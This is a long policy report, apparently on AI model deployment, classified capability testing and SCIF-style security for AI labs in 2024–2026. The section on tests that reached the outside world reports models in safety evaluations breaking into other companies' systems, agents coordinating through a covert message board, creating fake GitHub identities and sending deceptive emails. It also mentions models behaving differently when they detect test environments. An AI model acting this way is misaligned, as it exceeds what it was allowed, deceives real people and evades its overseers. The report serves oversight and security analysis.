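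ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil later than planned, even though the deployment involved no classified data. OpenAI expected to launch it in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026) in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*. It launched on August 31 after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Deploying a model on a Top Secret network in three months may be possible, but a developer would be unwise to promise that to a customer.

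The difference greatly affects how current the models on a classified network are. If a developer releases a new model every four months and each one needs the full process, an 18-month delay would always leave the network four or five versions behind. With a three-month delay, it would have the newest model for one month in every four and the previous one for the other three. Later versions from an approved company probably get through the process faster than its first, so the real gap under the old process may have been smaller.

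### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed the risk of depending on one supplier. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

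Michael described the department's reliance on Anthropic as a shocking discovery (Ma, 2026). He later said that relying on a single model was itself a mistake, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his argument for having several models.

The Pentagon depended on Anthropic for new models and for help when something went wrong. Unlike an ordinary supplier, Anthropic could not cut off the service, because it had no way to reach the copies of Claude on classified networks. Those copies would have kept running for as long as the servers did. But new versions were arriving every few months, so a copy that was no longer updated would soon have been well behind what adversaries could use.

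A March 5 memorandum gave Pentagon offices 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work, including everything on Maven, had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The removal ran somewhat late but went faster than many had expected. In February, a senior official had conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

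A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that changing the model itself is simple. The work is in adapting what people have built around it. Engineers have to find and test each program that calls the model, and the replacement needs its own security approvals. Prompts that staff have refined for months may work badly with another model. Kahn worried that users who had learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes would miss the different ones its successor made. She also noted that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months.

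Accounts of the result conflict. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. In the spring, Pentagon staff and contractors had told Reuters that Claude was better than the alternatives and that they were reluctant to give it up. Neither account shows which model did the job best, because Michael was defending the removal in court at the time and the staff were comparing Claude with earlier models.

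The court rulings left the Pentagon's ban in place. The district court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful, but in September the appeals court in Washington upheld an exclusion under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court's finding that the Secretary had stayed within his authority.

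### The NSA and Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA), though part of the Pentagon, kept using Anthropic's technology. Around April 2026 it began to deploy Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorized the agency to continue. By late May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, officials were finalizing a classified contract that omitted the "any lawful use" clause and included a provision to keep the model away from Americans' data. Intelligence officials hoped the contract would also make possible a deal with OpenAI, whose Pentagon agreement excluded the NSA.

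Anthropic reportedly sent the NSA engineers as well as model weights. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, says that about half a dozen of the company's engineers were working inside the agency. For a single demanding customer, that could make up for much of the missing feedback, since the engineers would be there when the model failed.

In late June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a newer version of Mythos, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The news came out the same week as a report that Mythos had found flaws in classified systems during a government test. California Telegraph's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool* reprints Russian state outlet RT's summary of a New York Times report, which linked the cutoff to export restrictions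 on Anthropic. It is not obvious why an export rule would affect an American agency, and RT is a poor source for the details.

How the cutoff worked matters for anyone planning a similar deployment. If Mythos 5 ran on the NSA's own isolated servers, Anthropic could not have withdrawn it, and the agency must have stopped some of its staff from using it. If those staff reached the model over a connection to outside servers, someone could have closed the connection immediately. The second arrangement is quite possible, because searching for flaws in public software does not always require a classified network. An agency that wants to be sure of keeping a model needs its own copy of the weights, hardware to run it, and permission from its political superiors.

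### Running or only agreed by December 2026

Public confirmation usually comes from an official's remark or a company announcement, and agencies seldom announce when they stop using a model. The list below therefore gives the latest publicly stated status.

| Deployment | Who hosts the weights | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 for intelligence agencies | Microsoft | Running since May 2024; the current version is not public |
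| OpenAI reasoning model on Venado | Los Alamos | Announced in January 2025; the current version is unclear |
| Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems | Amazon and Palantir | About 90 percent replaced by September 10, 2026, with the rest due out that month |
| ChatGPT and Grok on Maven | Not public | In use by September 2026 |
| Mythos at the NSA | Not public | In use from about April 2026; parts of the agency lost Mythos 5 in June |
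| Google, Nvidia and Reflection models under the May agreements | Not public | Agreed, with no confirmed use |
| New AI services from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle under the May agreements | The companies' own classified clouds | Agreed, with no public start date |
| GenAI.mil for classified work | Not public | Planned |

Google's status is the hardest to determine. A source told Reuters just before the May announcement that the company had signed a deal for classified work. Google already had hardware approved for Secret and Top Secret data and would not need Amazon's region or a new building, so its Gemini models may well be running on a classified network without any public announcement.

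## Testing models at classified levels, 2024 to 2026

Agencies put commercial models on classified networks mainly for their staff to use. Some officials also need to know what the same models could do for an enemy. They can test some of this on ordinary computers, but tests on the most dangerous subjects would reveal secrets.

### What a test can give away

Test questions can reveal as much as an analyst's everyday questions, since a weapons designer's prompts show which manufacturing problems designers worry about. The marking scheme is more sensitive because it contains the right answers. Even the scores can help a hostile government. A report that a model got eight of ten steps right, but failed at the fourth and seventh, would show that government which model to use and which steps still needed an expert.

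Hacking tests have the same problem. A realistic task might involve an unpatched flaw in a military network, and comparing a model with the NSA's own hackers would reveal how skilled those hackers are.

Testers without access to secrets can write substitute questions from public sources. These questions measure general skill well but are weakest at the edge of public knowledge, where the danger lies. A physics professor might be alarmed by a fluent answer about bomb design that a weapons designer would recognize as nonsense. It would be worse for the professor to overlook a dull remark that contained crucial missing information, which the designer would recognize.

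### The nuclear agency and Claude

The nuclear weapons agency NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency's specialists red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, deliberately trying to make it share dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment, which is plausible because the work started a month before Microsoft's GPT-4 service went live. The pilot later included the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

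Neither side appears to have published the testers' findings. Anthropic could not have done this work alone, because the hardest questions would have involved Restricted Data and its staff could not lawfully have checked the answers.

After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic turned to prevention. NNSA drew up a list of signs for telling worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about reactors, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless.

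To test the classifier, NNSA could not share classified examples, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic says it used sample prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the labels to NNSA, whose staff marked them right or wrong. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

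In this test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms on the harmless ones and labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were concerning. In a set of 300, that would be about 220 concerning prompts and 80 harmless ones, and the classifier would have missed 11 or 12 of the concerning prompts. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 percent of harmless prompts on average would still have a 5 percent chance of flagging none in a sample of 80.

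Small error rates matter because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations on nuclear subjects, and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches about 95 of those and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations.

Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East had prompted many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of their conversations. A further step that summarizes several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

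The classifier project between NNSA and Anthropic is the best public example of a classified test leading to a fix. Without revealing its secrets, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that uncleared staff could use on the company's ordinary systems. But the list may leave out the most sensitive signs, so the classifier could be least reliable on the conversations that would most worry a weapons designer. The project also took well over a year, during which Anthropic released several new models.

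### The 2024 memorandum

President Joe Biden tried to make classified testing of AI models routine. On October 24, 2024, he signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It assigned voluntary unclassified testing to the AI Safety Institute, a small body within the federal standards agency NIST, and classified testing to agencies with secret expertise.

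| Subject | Who was to act | What they had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of whether models could speed up attacks | February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department, mainly NNSA | Seek to develop rapid tests, including some that used Restricted Data | February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Complete a first evaluation of a frontier model | April 2025 |
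| Chemical and biological weapons | Energy and Homeland Security Departments, with the institute | Write a plan for classified tests | May 2025 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Energy Department | Set up a pilot project with suitable facilities | July 2025 |

Biden's most detailed instructions covered testing models for nuclear risks. NNSA was to have automated question sets, an interface for human red-teamers, and technical and legal arrangements for quickly moving a company's private model into government facilities. It had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model at the right classification level. Testers were to test the model as received and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, because anyone who stole the weights could fine-tune them too.

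The chemical and biological plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. Treaties ban both kinds of weapons, and a government laboratory that repeatedly asks a model for a better pathogen could look like a weapons program to a foreign observer.

All these deadlines fell after President Trump took office in January 2025. The memorandum stayed formally in force until June 2026, when a new presidential memorandum on AI and national security replaced it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NNSA kept working with Anthropic in the meantime. Neither the NSA nor the Energy Department seems to have published an evaluation under Biden's orders, and there seems to be no public confirmation that they met the deadlines.

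The institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also moved into classified work. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the testing would take place in classified environments. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder. Developers also gave it versions with weaker safeguards so that testers could measure what the models were able to do, including on tasks they would normally refuse.

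### Executive Order 14409

Trump gave the NSA a central role in cyber testing in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026. An earlier draft called for developers to provide 90 days of access before release. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that he rejected that draft a few hours before a planned signing ceremony in May because he did not want to slow American companies down. The final version allows up to 30 days. White House adviser David Sacks said companies could comply without delaying their releases.

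The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process, a standard set of tests for measuring how well AI models can hack. In the same period, they had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Other offices were to help with both tasks. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that score, after consulting CISA's director and several White House officials. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

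The other task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If the model would be, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before sending it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or banks. The company can also help choose those partners, who use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get the model.

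The 30 days therefore come before the model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. A company that already gives selected customers a preview would have to start even earlier. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that posed no hacking risk but was very helpful to a bomb maker would not be a covered frontier model. Nuclear, chemical and biological testing therefore still depends on other agreements.

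The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that companies can decline to hand over a model but cannot decline the label. The NSA would find it hard to label an unreleased model it had never seen, but once the model was public, the agency could sign up and test it like anyone else.

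The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises more practical doubts. A major developer might not take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new funding and doesn't specify who will do the technical work of building the benchmark.

### The unpublished August framework

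The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The threshold for covered models is classified, but the framework is not. An official told Axios that the administration did not have to broadcast things just because they were unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

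Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people who attended briefings the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Open models are exempt. Officials can download and test them on any computer, but only after their public release.

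During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments that keep detailed logs of who uses them. The accounts do not mention SCIFs, so a well-guarded company data center might qualify. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they want models as close as possible to the public version. Testing a near-final model makes the results more relevant but leaves the developer little time to fix anything before launch.

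The framework would also limit employees' access to the model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the limit goes further than most proposals for regulating AI, which focus on release and leave out a company's private use of its own models. Developers use their newest models for research and programming, so a month without the best one would slow work on its successor. The limit could also be read more narrowly, to mean that only staff working on the review could open the copy under review, while their colleagues kept using another copy.

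### What agencies have tested since

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland that the agency wanted access to all the models. He did not name the companies the NSA was talking to or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* concluded that his remarks did not show that the framework was fully in operation.

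By then the NSA was already experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos, outside the framework as far as public statements show. Officials said it was testing the defenses of American military networks and looking for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The administration had lifted the restrictions that cut off parts of the agency from Mythos 5 in June.

By December the reviews had apparently gone much further. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei does not identify the models or explain what rejection involved, and no official has confirmed the account. If it is right, the voluntary framework works partly like a licensing system, which the order does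 not authorize. The government has other ways to apply pressure. Earlier in the year it made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

VandeHei also describes a discovery made by the companies rather than by government testers. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though they saw no immediate threat.

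Officials may have had no option but to make a request. The companies paid for this research and did it themselves, so officials probably could not classify the mathematics as Secret.

### Three places to run a test

Kosiba's "access" could mean several things. Government testers could query a model on the company's servers. The company could send the model's weights to a government enclave, a separately protected part of a government network. Or the company's cleared employees could run the government's tests in the company's SCIF.

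| Where the model runs | Who could learn the government's secrets | Who could get at the weights | Computing needed | How deep the test can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's ordinary servers | Nobody, if testers send only unclassified questions | Only the company | None beyond what the company already has | Deep on general skill, with weaker safeguards if the company agrees; no classified questions |
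| Government enclave | Cleared government staff and contractors | The company and the enclave's operators | At least one server, and racks of new chips for long tests | Classified questions, fine-tuning and a look inside the model, if the staff have the skill |
| Company's own SCIF | A few named employees, as well as the government | Only the company, apart from official inspections | The same, bought by the company and fitted into an accredited room | As deep as the company's cleared experts can go |

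Testing on the company's servers is the easiest to arrange. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government testers working with its systems at several stages of development, which would not be possible with a frozen model shipped to another site. Testers can start on the day the model is ready and run thousands of attempts. But they cannot ask classified questions, even if the company promises not to read the prompts, because the servers are not authorized for classified data.

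A government enclave solves that problem but creates others. The developer has to trust the operators with its most valuable asset. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would make those systems a target. The Next Web reports that intelligence agencies' classified networks lack the newest chips, which has kept the agencies from fully testing recent models.

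A lack of skilled testers may be the bigger limit. To find out the most a model can do, testers have to write good instructions, connect the right tools and sometimes fine-tune it. Most of the people who know how to do this for a frontier model work for its developer, so a weak result might only show that the testers used the model badly. The engineers whom Anthropic reportedly sent to the NSA could help. Any copy that testers fine-tune on classified data has to stay in the enclave until someone destroys it.

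No developer seems to have described running a classified test in its own SCIF, though this would have advantages for both the developer and the government. The weights would stay in the company's custody, and the people who trained the model could investigate a strange answer the same day. However, colleagues who are not US citizens would have to stay outside, and the company would be evaluating its own model. Having a government scorer in the room, with sole access to the answers, would remove much of that conflict of interest.

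Testing requires a modest amount of computing at either kind of secure site. Suppose testers give a model 200 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and three hours per attempt. Those 6,000 hours of work would take five days with 50 attempts running at once, and a single rack of Grace Blackwell chips could probably handle them.

Timing is a harder problem, because Trump's order allows 30 days and the fastest reported figure for bringing a new AI company onto classified networks is just under three months. Biden's deadline for nuclear tests avoided this because its 30 days started only when NNSA had the model in the right place. Under Trump's order, any time spent moving the model reduces the time left for testing. An enclave could still work if officials approved the servers, software and transfer route in advance, so that each new model required only a change of weights. A company's SCIF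 would also have to be ready beforehand, since building one takes nine months even in a fast case. For most models, testers would do better to start with unclassified questions on the company's servers and use the secure site only for models that look dangerous.

### Tests that reached the outside world

Accidents in 2026 provided a different reason to isolate tests. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that one of their models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test, according to Nolan.

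In Meta's case, a testing firm called Irregular had set up a hacking exercise incorrectly, giving the Muse Spark 1.1 model an internet connection it was not supposed to have. The model found a flaw in another company's service, got in and made unauthorized changes. Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a closed environment, because the exercise was already connected to the internet. The firm described Anthropic's incident as the same type of mistake.

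OpenAI's incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's researchers traced it to early May, when AI agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model were struggling with their security tasks. The agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time the notes became a kind of message board, where the agents shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work.

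The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the models it was testing internet access and switched off important safeguards to see what the models could do. It counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain real software. The 19 actions came from a few connected patterns of behavior. The researchers do not fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

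An air gap would have prevented the harm to outsiders in all of these cases. Classified networks already have one, which makes them a natural place for dangerous tests, but the air gap is not enough by itself. An agent that left its exercise on a shared classified network would reach other agencies' computers instead of Hugging Face's, and the damage might be worse. The test servers therefore need their own closed network inside the classified one. OpenAI's agents also coordinated within the company's own systems, so testers have to monitor shared storage as well as outside connections.

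Isolation makes a test less realistic. Real hackers search for documentation, download tools, and study the people who run their target. In a sealed room, the model can use only what the testers have brought in, so it may fail because it lacks a free program that any attacker could download. Testers can copy large software libraries into the site and build imitation companies with their own websites and email. Simulating people is harder, which matters because the British results suggest that these models attack partly by tricking people. A model might also notice that its surroundings are fake and behave differently.

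Classified sites allow more realistic tests of break-ins, because the NSA can test a model against the actual defenses of a military network, which no commercial testing firm could copy. The best arrangement may be to test break-ins against real classified systems in isolation, and to test deception elsewhere with volunteers who know they will receive misleading messages.

### Secret tests and secret rules

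A column in Semafor defends the secrecy, arguing that the reviews are not really safety certificates, since nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. It says the government mostly gains a head start in using new hacking abilities and defending against them, which it would want to keep private anyway. Secrecy also protects the benchmark, because published questions tend to end up in training data and a later model might answer them from memory. And a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to fall just below it.

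The same column raises the objection that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, similarly complained that the framework cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what it contains. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, argued that oversight should happen where people can see and question it. Smaller developers worry that customers may start to prefer models with a government review, which makers of open models cannot get.

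These objections are strongest against secret rules. A driving examiner can keep the route secret and still publish the pass mark and the way to appeal. Officials could publish who decides, how long a review lasts, what happens to the weights afterwards and how a developer can challenge a decision, without releasing any test questions. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), senators have asked which agencies decide, whether independent experts take part and what appeal or remedy a developer has. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers toward Chinese models.

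A more practical problem arises when a developer cannot see the test results. Suppose the NSA finds that a model is unusually good at attacking one type of industrial controller. If it tells the company only that the model is covered, the engineers will not know whether to retrain it, add a filter or warn the controller's manufacturer. The company needs either cleared employees who can read the full report or an unclassified summary precise enough to act on. NNSA's list of warning signs was such a summary, but preparing one within a 30-day review would take practice.

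In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI was under orders to stop publishing its findings. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) supports a strong role for the NSA but argues that published research helps other testers and companies. Its main example is CAISI's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which gave American businesses a reason to avoid those models and would have been of little use to customers if it had been classified.

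The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA's two roles. The agency helps set the standard and its director decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research and development centers, which are independent organizations that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements, assess the models, while the agencies still make the final decision. It suggests four centers, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

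The idea is practical because these centers already have secure facilities, cleared technical staff and Pentagon contracts, while private auditors would first have to find secure rooms. The centers also take no money from the developers whose models they would judge, but they are less independent of the government. The NSA sponsors one of the four, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, which makes that center a questionable choice to check the NSA's work.

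The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost but considers this manageable. Thirty days leaves little time for a second full round of tests. The centers could avoid most of the added time by checking the benchmark before any model arrives and re-scoring a sample of the NSA's results afterwards.

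## Private sites modelled on the SCIF, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, several groups have proposed that AI developers keep their own secrets, chiefly their models' weights and the research methods behind them, in sites built like SCIFs. Foreign intelligence services want these secrets as well as the government secrets that classified test sites protect. A developer's site would not legally be a SCIF, because only the government can accredit one.

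### From a reading room to a locked-down lab

The most modest proposal concerns outside auditors. In January 2024 a large model leaked after Mistral, a French developer, shared it with a few other companies. Meta's LLaMA had earlier appeared on the message board 4chan a week after its announcement. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish expected developers to respond to such leaks by limiting auditors to sending a model questions remotely. That would keep the weights safe, but auditors who cannot examine a model's internals may miss weaknesses and can hardly study how it works.

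One proposal was for secure reading rooms, where auditors would hand in their phones and bags at the door. Inside, they would have full access to the weights, but they could not carry out paper or flash drives. They would remember some of what they saw, but far too little to rebuild a model. A cheaper option was a locked-down laptop with no USB port or printer connection, used only as a screen and keyboard for the company's servers.

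Volkov and colleagues thought SCIFs gave a lot of security for a small investment, but left estimating the costs to later work. They were probably right about the room itself. At Adamo Security's prices for very small SCIFs, a 200-square-foot reading room would cost roughly $180,000 to $360,000. But an auditor who studies a frontier model's internals also needs racks of chips. A cable to the company's main cluster would give the auditor access to chips there, but a thief could then attack the cluster instead of the room.

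Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted all research staff to work in SCIFs. His June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* argues that a lab's techniques matter at least as much as its weights and are very easy to steal. A spy could learn the techniques at a San Francisco party or by looking through an office window, and they might help China as much as having a computing cluster ten times larger. He estimated that only dozens of people needed to know the details of a given breakthrough, few enough for a lab to vet and monitor closely.

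His plan also included air-gapped data centers with the physical security of a military base, government clearances for staff, and constant trial attacks by the NSA or a similar body. He did not think companies could manage this alone. A security expert had told him that, even after a private crash program, China could probably steal a lab's weights if it made that its top priority. He told critics who feared a slowdown that American labs would keep their lead even at 90 percent of their normal speed, but would lose all of it if their secrets leaked.

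*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the company Gladstone AI, plans for a project that private labs would run under government supervision. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a working data center with former special forces operators. They concluded that the project would need a new building, partly because protection against TEMPEST attacks means keeping servers well away from the walls, which changes the layout of the whole campus. Several teams had looked into retrofitting an existing data center and had tentatively concluded that it could not be done.

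Harris and Harris proposed building far from cities, where spies have fewer places to hide, and involving intelligence agencies from the start of the design. They also described a threat that a SCIF's walls do little to stop. According to the operators, an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for six months or more. In a race with China, the lab might then have to move its weights to a less secure site, so protecting them from theft also means protecting the building from sabotage. The report omits the method and most of the sources' names, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

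### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, provides a scale that ranks sites by the attackers they can stop. Most discussions of how much of this protection developers need use that scale. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report.

| Level | Attackers the site should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
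| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | The leading state hacking groups, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

RAND is less confident about SL5, the highest level, than about SL4. It says an SL4 system can "likely" stop most of the operations it faces, but only that someone could plausibly claim the same of an SL5 system.

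The 2024 report covered only model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same levels to research techniques, which are harder to protect. A company can keep weights on a few servers, but its techniques are also in documents, chat threads and employees' heads.

Features of a SCIF appear at the top two levels. At SL4, staff work in soundproofed rooms with radio shielding and no Wi-Fi, and leave their personal devices outside. At SL5, staff work on the most sensitive ideas only in isolated, hardened facilities. They need clearances or "an equivalent verification process", face limits on travel, and may have to live on site. A researcher with access to one of the most sensitive compartments could not enter another, which is a severe restriction in a field where people often combine ideas from several projects.

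Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a given level of protection would take and leave developers to decide whether to aim for SL5. Their experts disagreed about the most expensive physical measures. Some from ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential. Defense contractors and officials have the same argument about TEMPEST, and outsiders cannot settle it because most evidence about foreign interception is secret.

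### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest security level into requirements that a builder or network engineer could start to use. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, published this preliminary draft a year later. The task force's technical group has about 100 members from AI labs, government and data-center companies. The acknowledgments list senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, who do not necessarily endorse the whole draft.

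The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is intended mainly for a lab whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a lab would get much of a model's value from using it internally, so it could accept a site that does not serve the public.

The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Six months is too short to build a facility or redesign a chip, so the draft covers only the work that has to start years ahead. Bryan Construction estimates that a new secure building takes 18 to 24 months, so a lab that wants one by the end of 2028 would need to start designing it by the middle of 2027.

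A red zone is an area where staff may process or store protected information. A black zone has no network path to that information, though it can be in the same building. Every device on the protected network must be in a red zone, including a researcher's terminal in a San Francisco office.

Red zones follow ICD 705 closely, with continuous walls, soundproofing, alarms and TEMPEST measures. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from following an employee in. Two authorized people must be present at all times. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing in red zones. Teams at different sites therefore could not discuss protected work by video, which many government SCIFs allow.

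The protected network is air-gapped from the internet, but it can link several sites. Traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Even this may not be enough over long distances against a state attacker.

Training data and software still have to come in from outside. They first go to a separate staging area, where automated tools scan for material meant to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no current tool can reliably detect such material from a sophisticated attacker. The draft requires the screening anyway, along with research into better methods.

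The weights of the most sensitive models stay in weight enclaves, which are smaller, more restricted parts of the network. Each enclave occupies a single site and contains the servers used to train, run or study the model. It runs only code that has passed tests and carries a digital signature, so engineers cannot try out commands there as they normally would. They develop code elsewhere on the protected network, where AI-written experiments also run in confined environments.

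Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a slow connection is meant to carry the answers while making it impractical to steal the weights, even if nobody notices the attempt.

The draft does not set the limit, which is hard to choose. Suppose the weights take up a terabyte and the limit is 100 kilobits per second. A thief using the whole connection would need about two and a half years to copy them. The same connection could carry around 2,000 words of text per second, enough for a few dozen AI agents writing at once. A lab with thousands of agents might want a connection 100 times faster, which would let a thief copy the weights in nine days.

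Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending less text out of the enclave. The lab could, for example, remove a model's working notes from its answers or summarize results before they leave. It could also bring into the enclave other systems that need a lot of data. They accept that a lab will need different protections if its outputs are not much smaller than its weights.

The draft replaces government clearances with five private tiers. Everyone completes a form modeled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire for government clearance applicants. The top two tiers also require interviews with the employee and their references. The company repeats its checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest.

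The highest tier is meant for people who look after the weights, but only its members may enter a red zone without an escort. Every terminal is in a red zone, so a researcher who used the network daily would need either the highest tier or an escort each time. The tier could therefore grow to include many more people than those who look after the weights.

The company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the site. In a government project, the site security manager oversees construction, and one who did the same at a private site would be approving their own work. The chief security officer would be a better choice, but would still be under pressure to approve a hall that the company had just spent billions on.

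The authors list private accreditation as an open question and do not claim that it gives the same assurance as government accreditation. A lab could improve private accreditation fairly cheaply by hiring outside inspectors, perhaps former accrediting officials, and agreeing in advance not to open the site without their approval.

### An SL5 site and a government SCIF compared

The draft is stricter than the government's rules in several places. The elements it lacks are mostly legal powers and services that a private company cannot provide for itself.

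| Feature | Government SCIF | Private site under the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Continuous walls, floor and ceiling, with alarms | The same |
| Alarm response when material is left out | 15 minutes with security in depth, 5 without | 5 minutes |
| Radio shielding | Where the TEMPEST review calls for it | Around every red zone, with shielded racks in weight enclaves |
| Protected conduit for cables leaving the secure area | For unencrypted classified traffic | For all weight-enclave traffic, including encrypted traffic |
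| Encryption between sites | NSA-certified devices | Two commercial devices in series |
| Staff | Government clearances and SCI access | Private vetting |
| Final approval | Government accrediting official | The company's own security chief or site manager |
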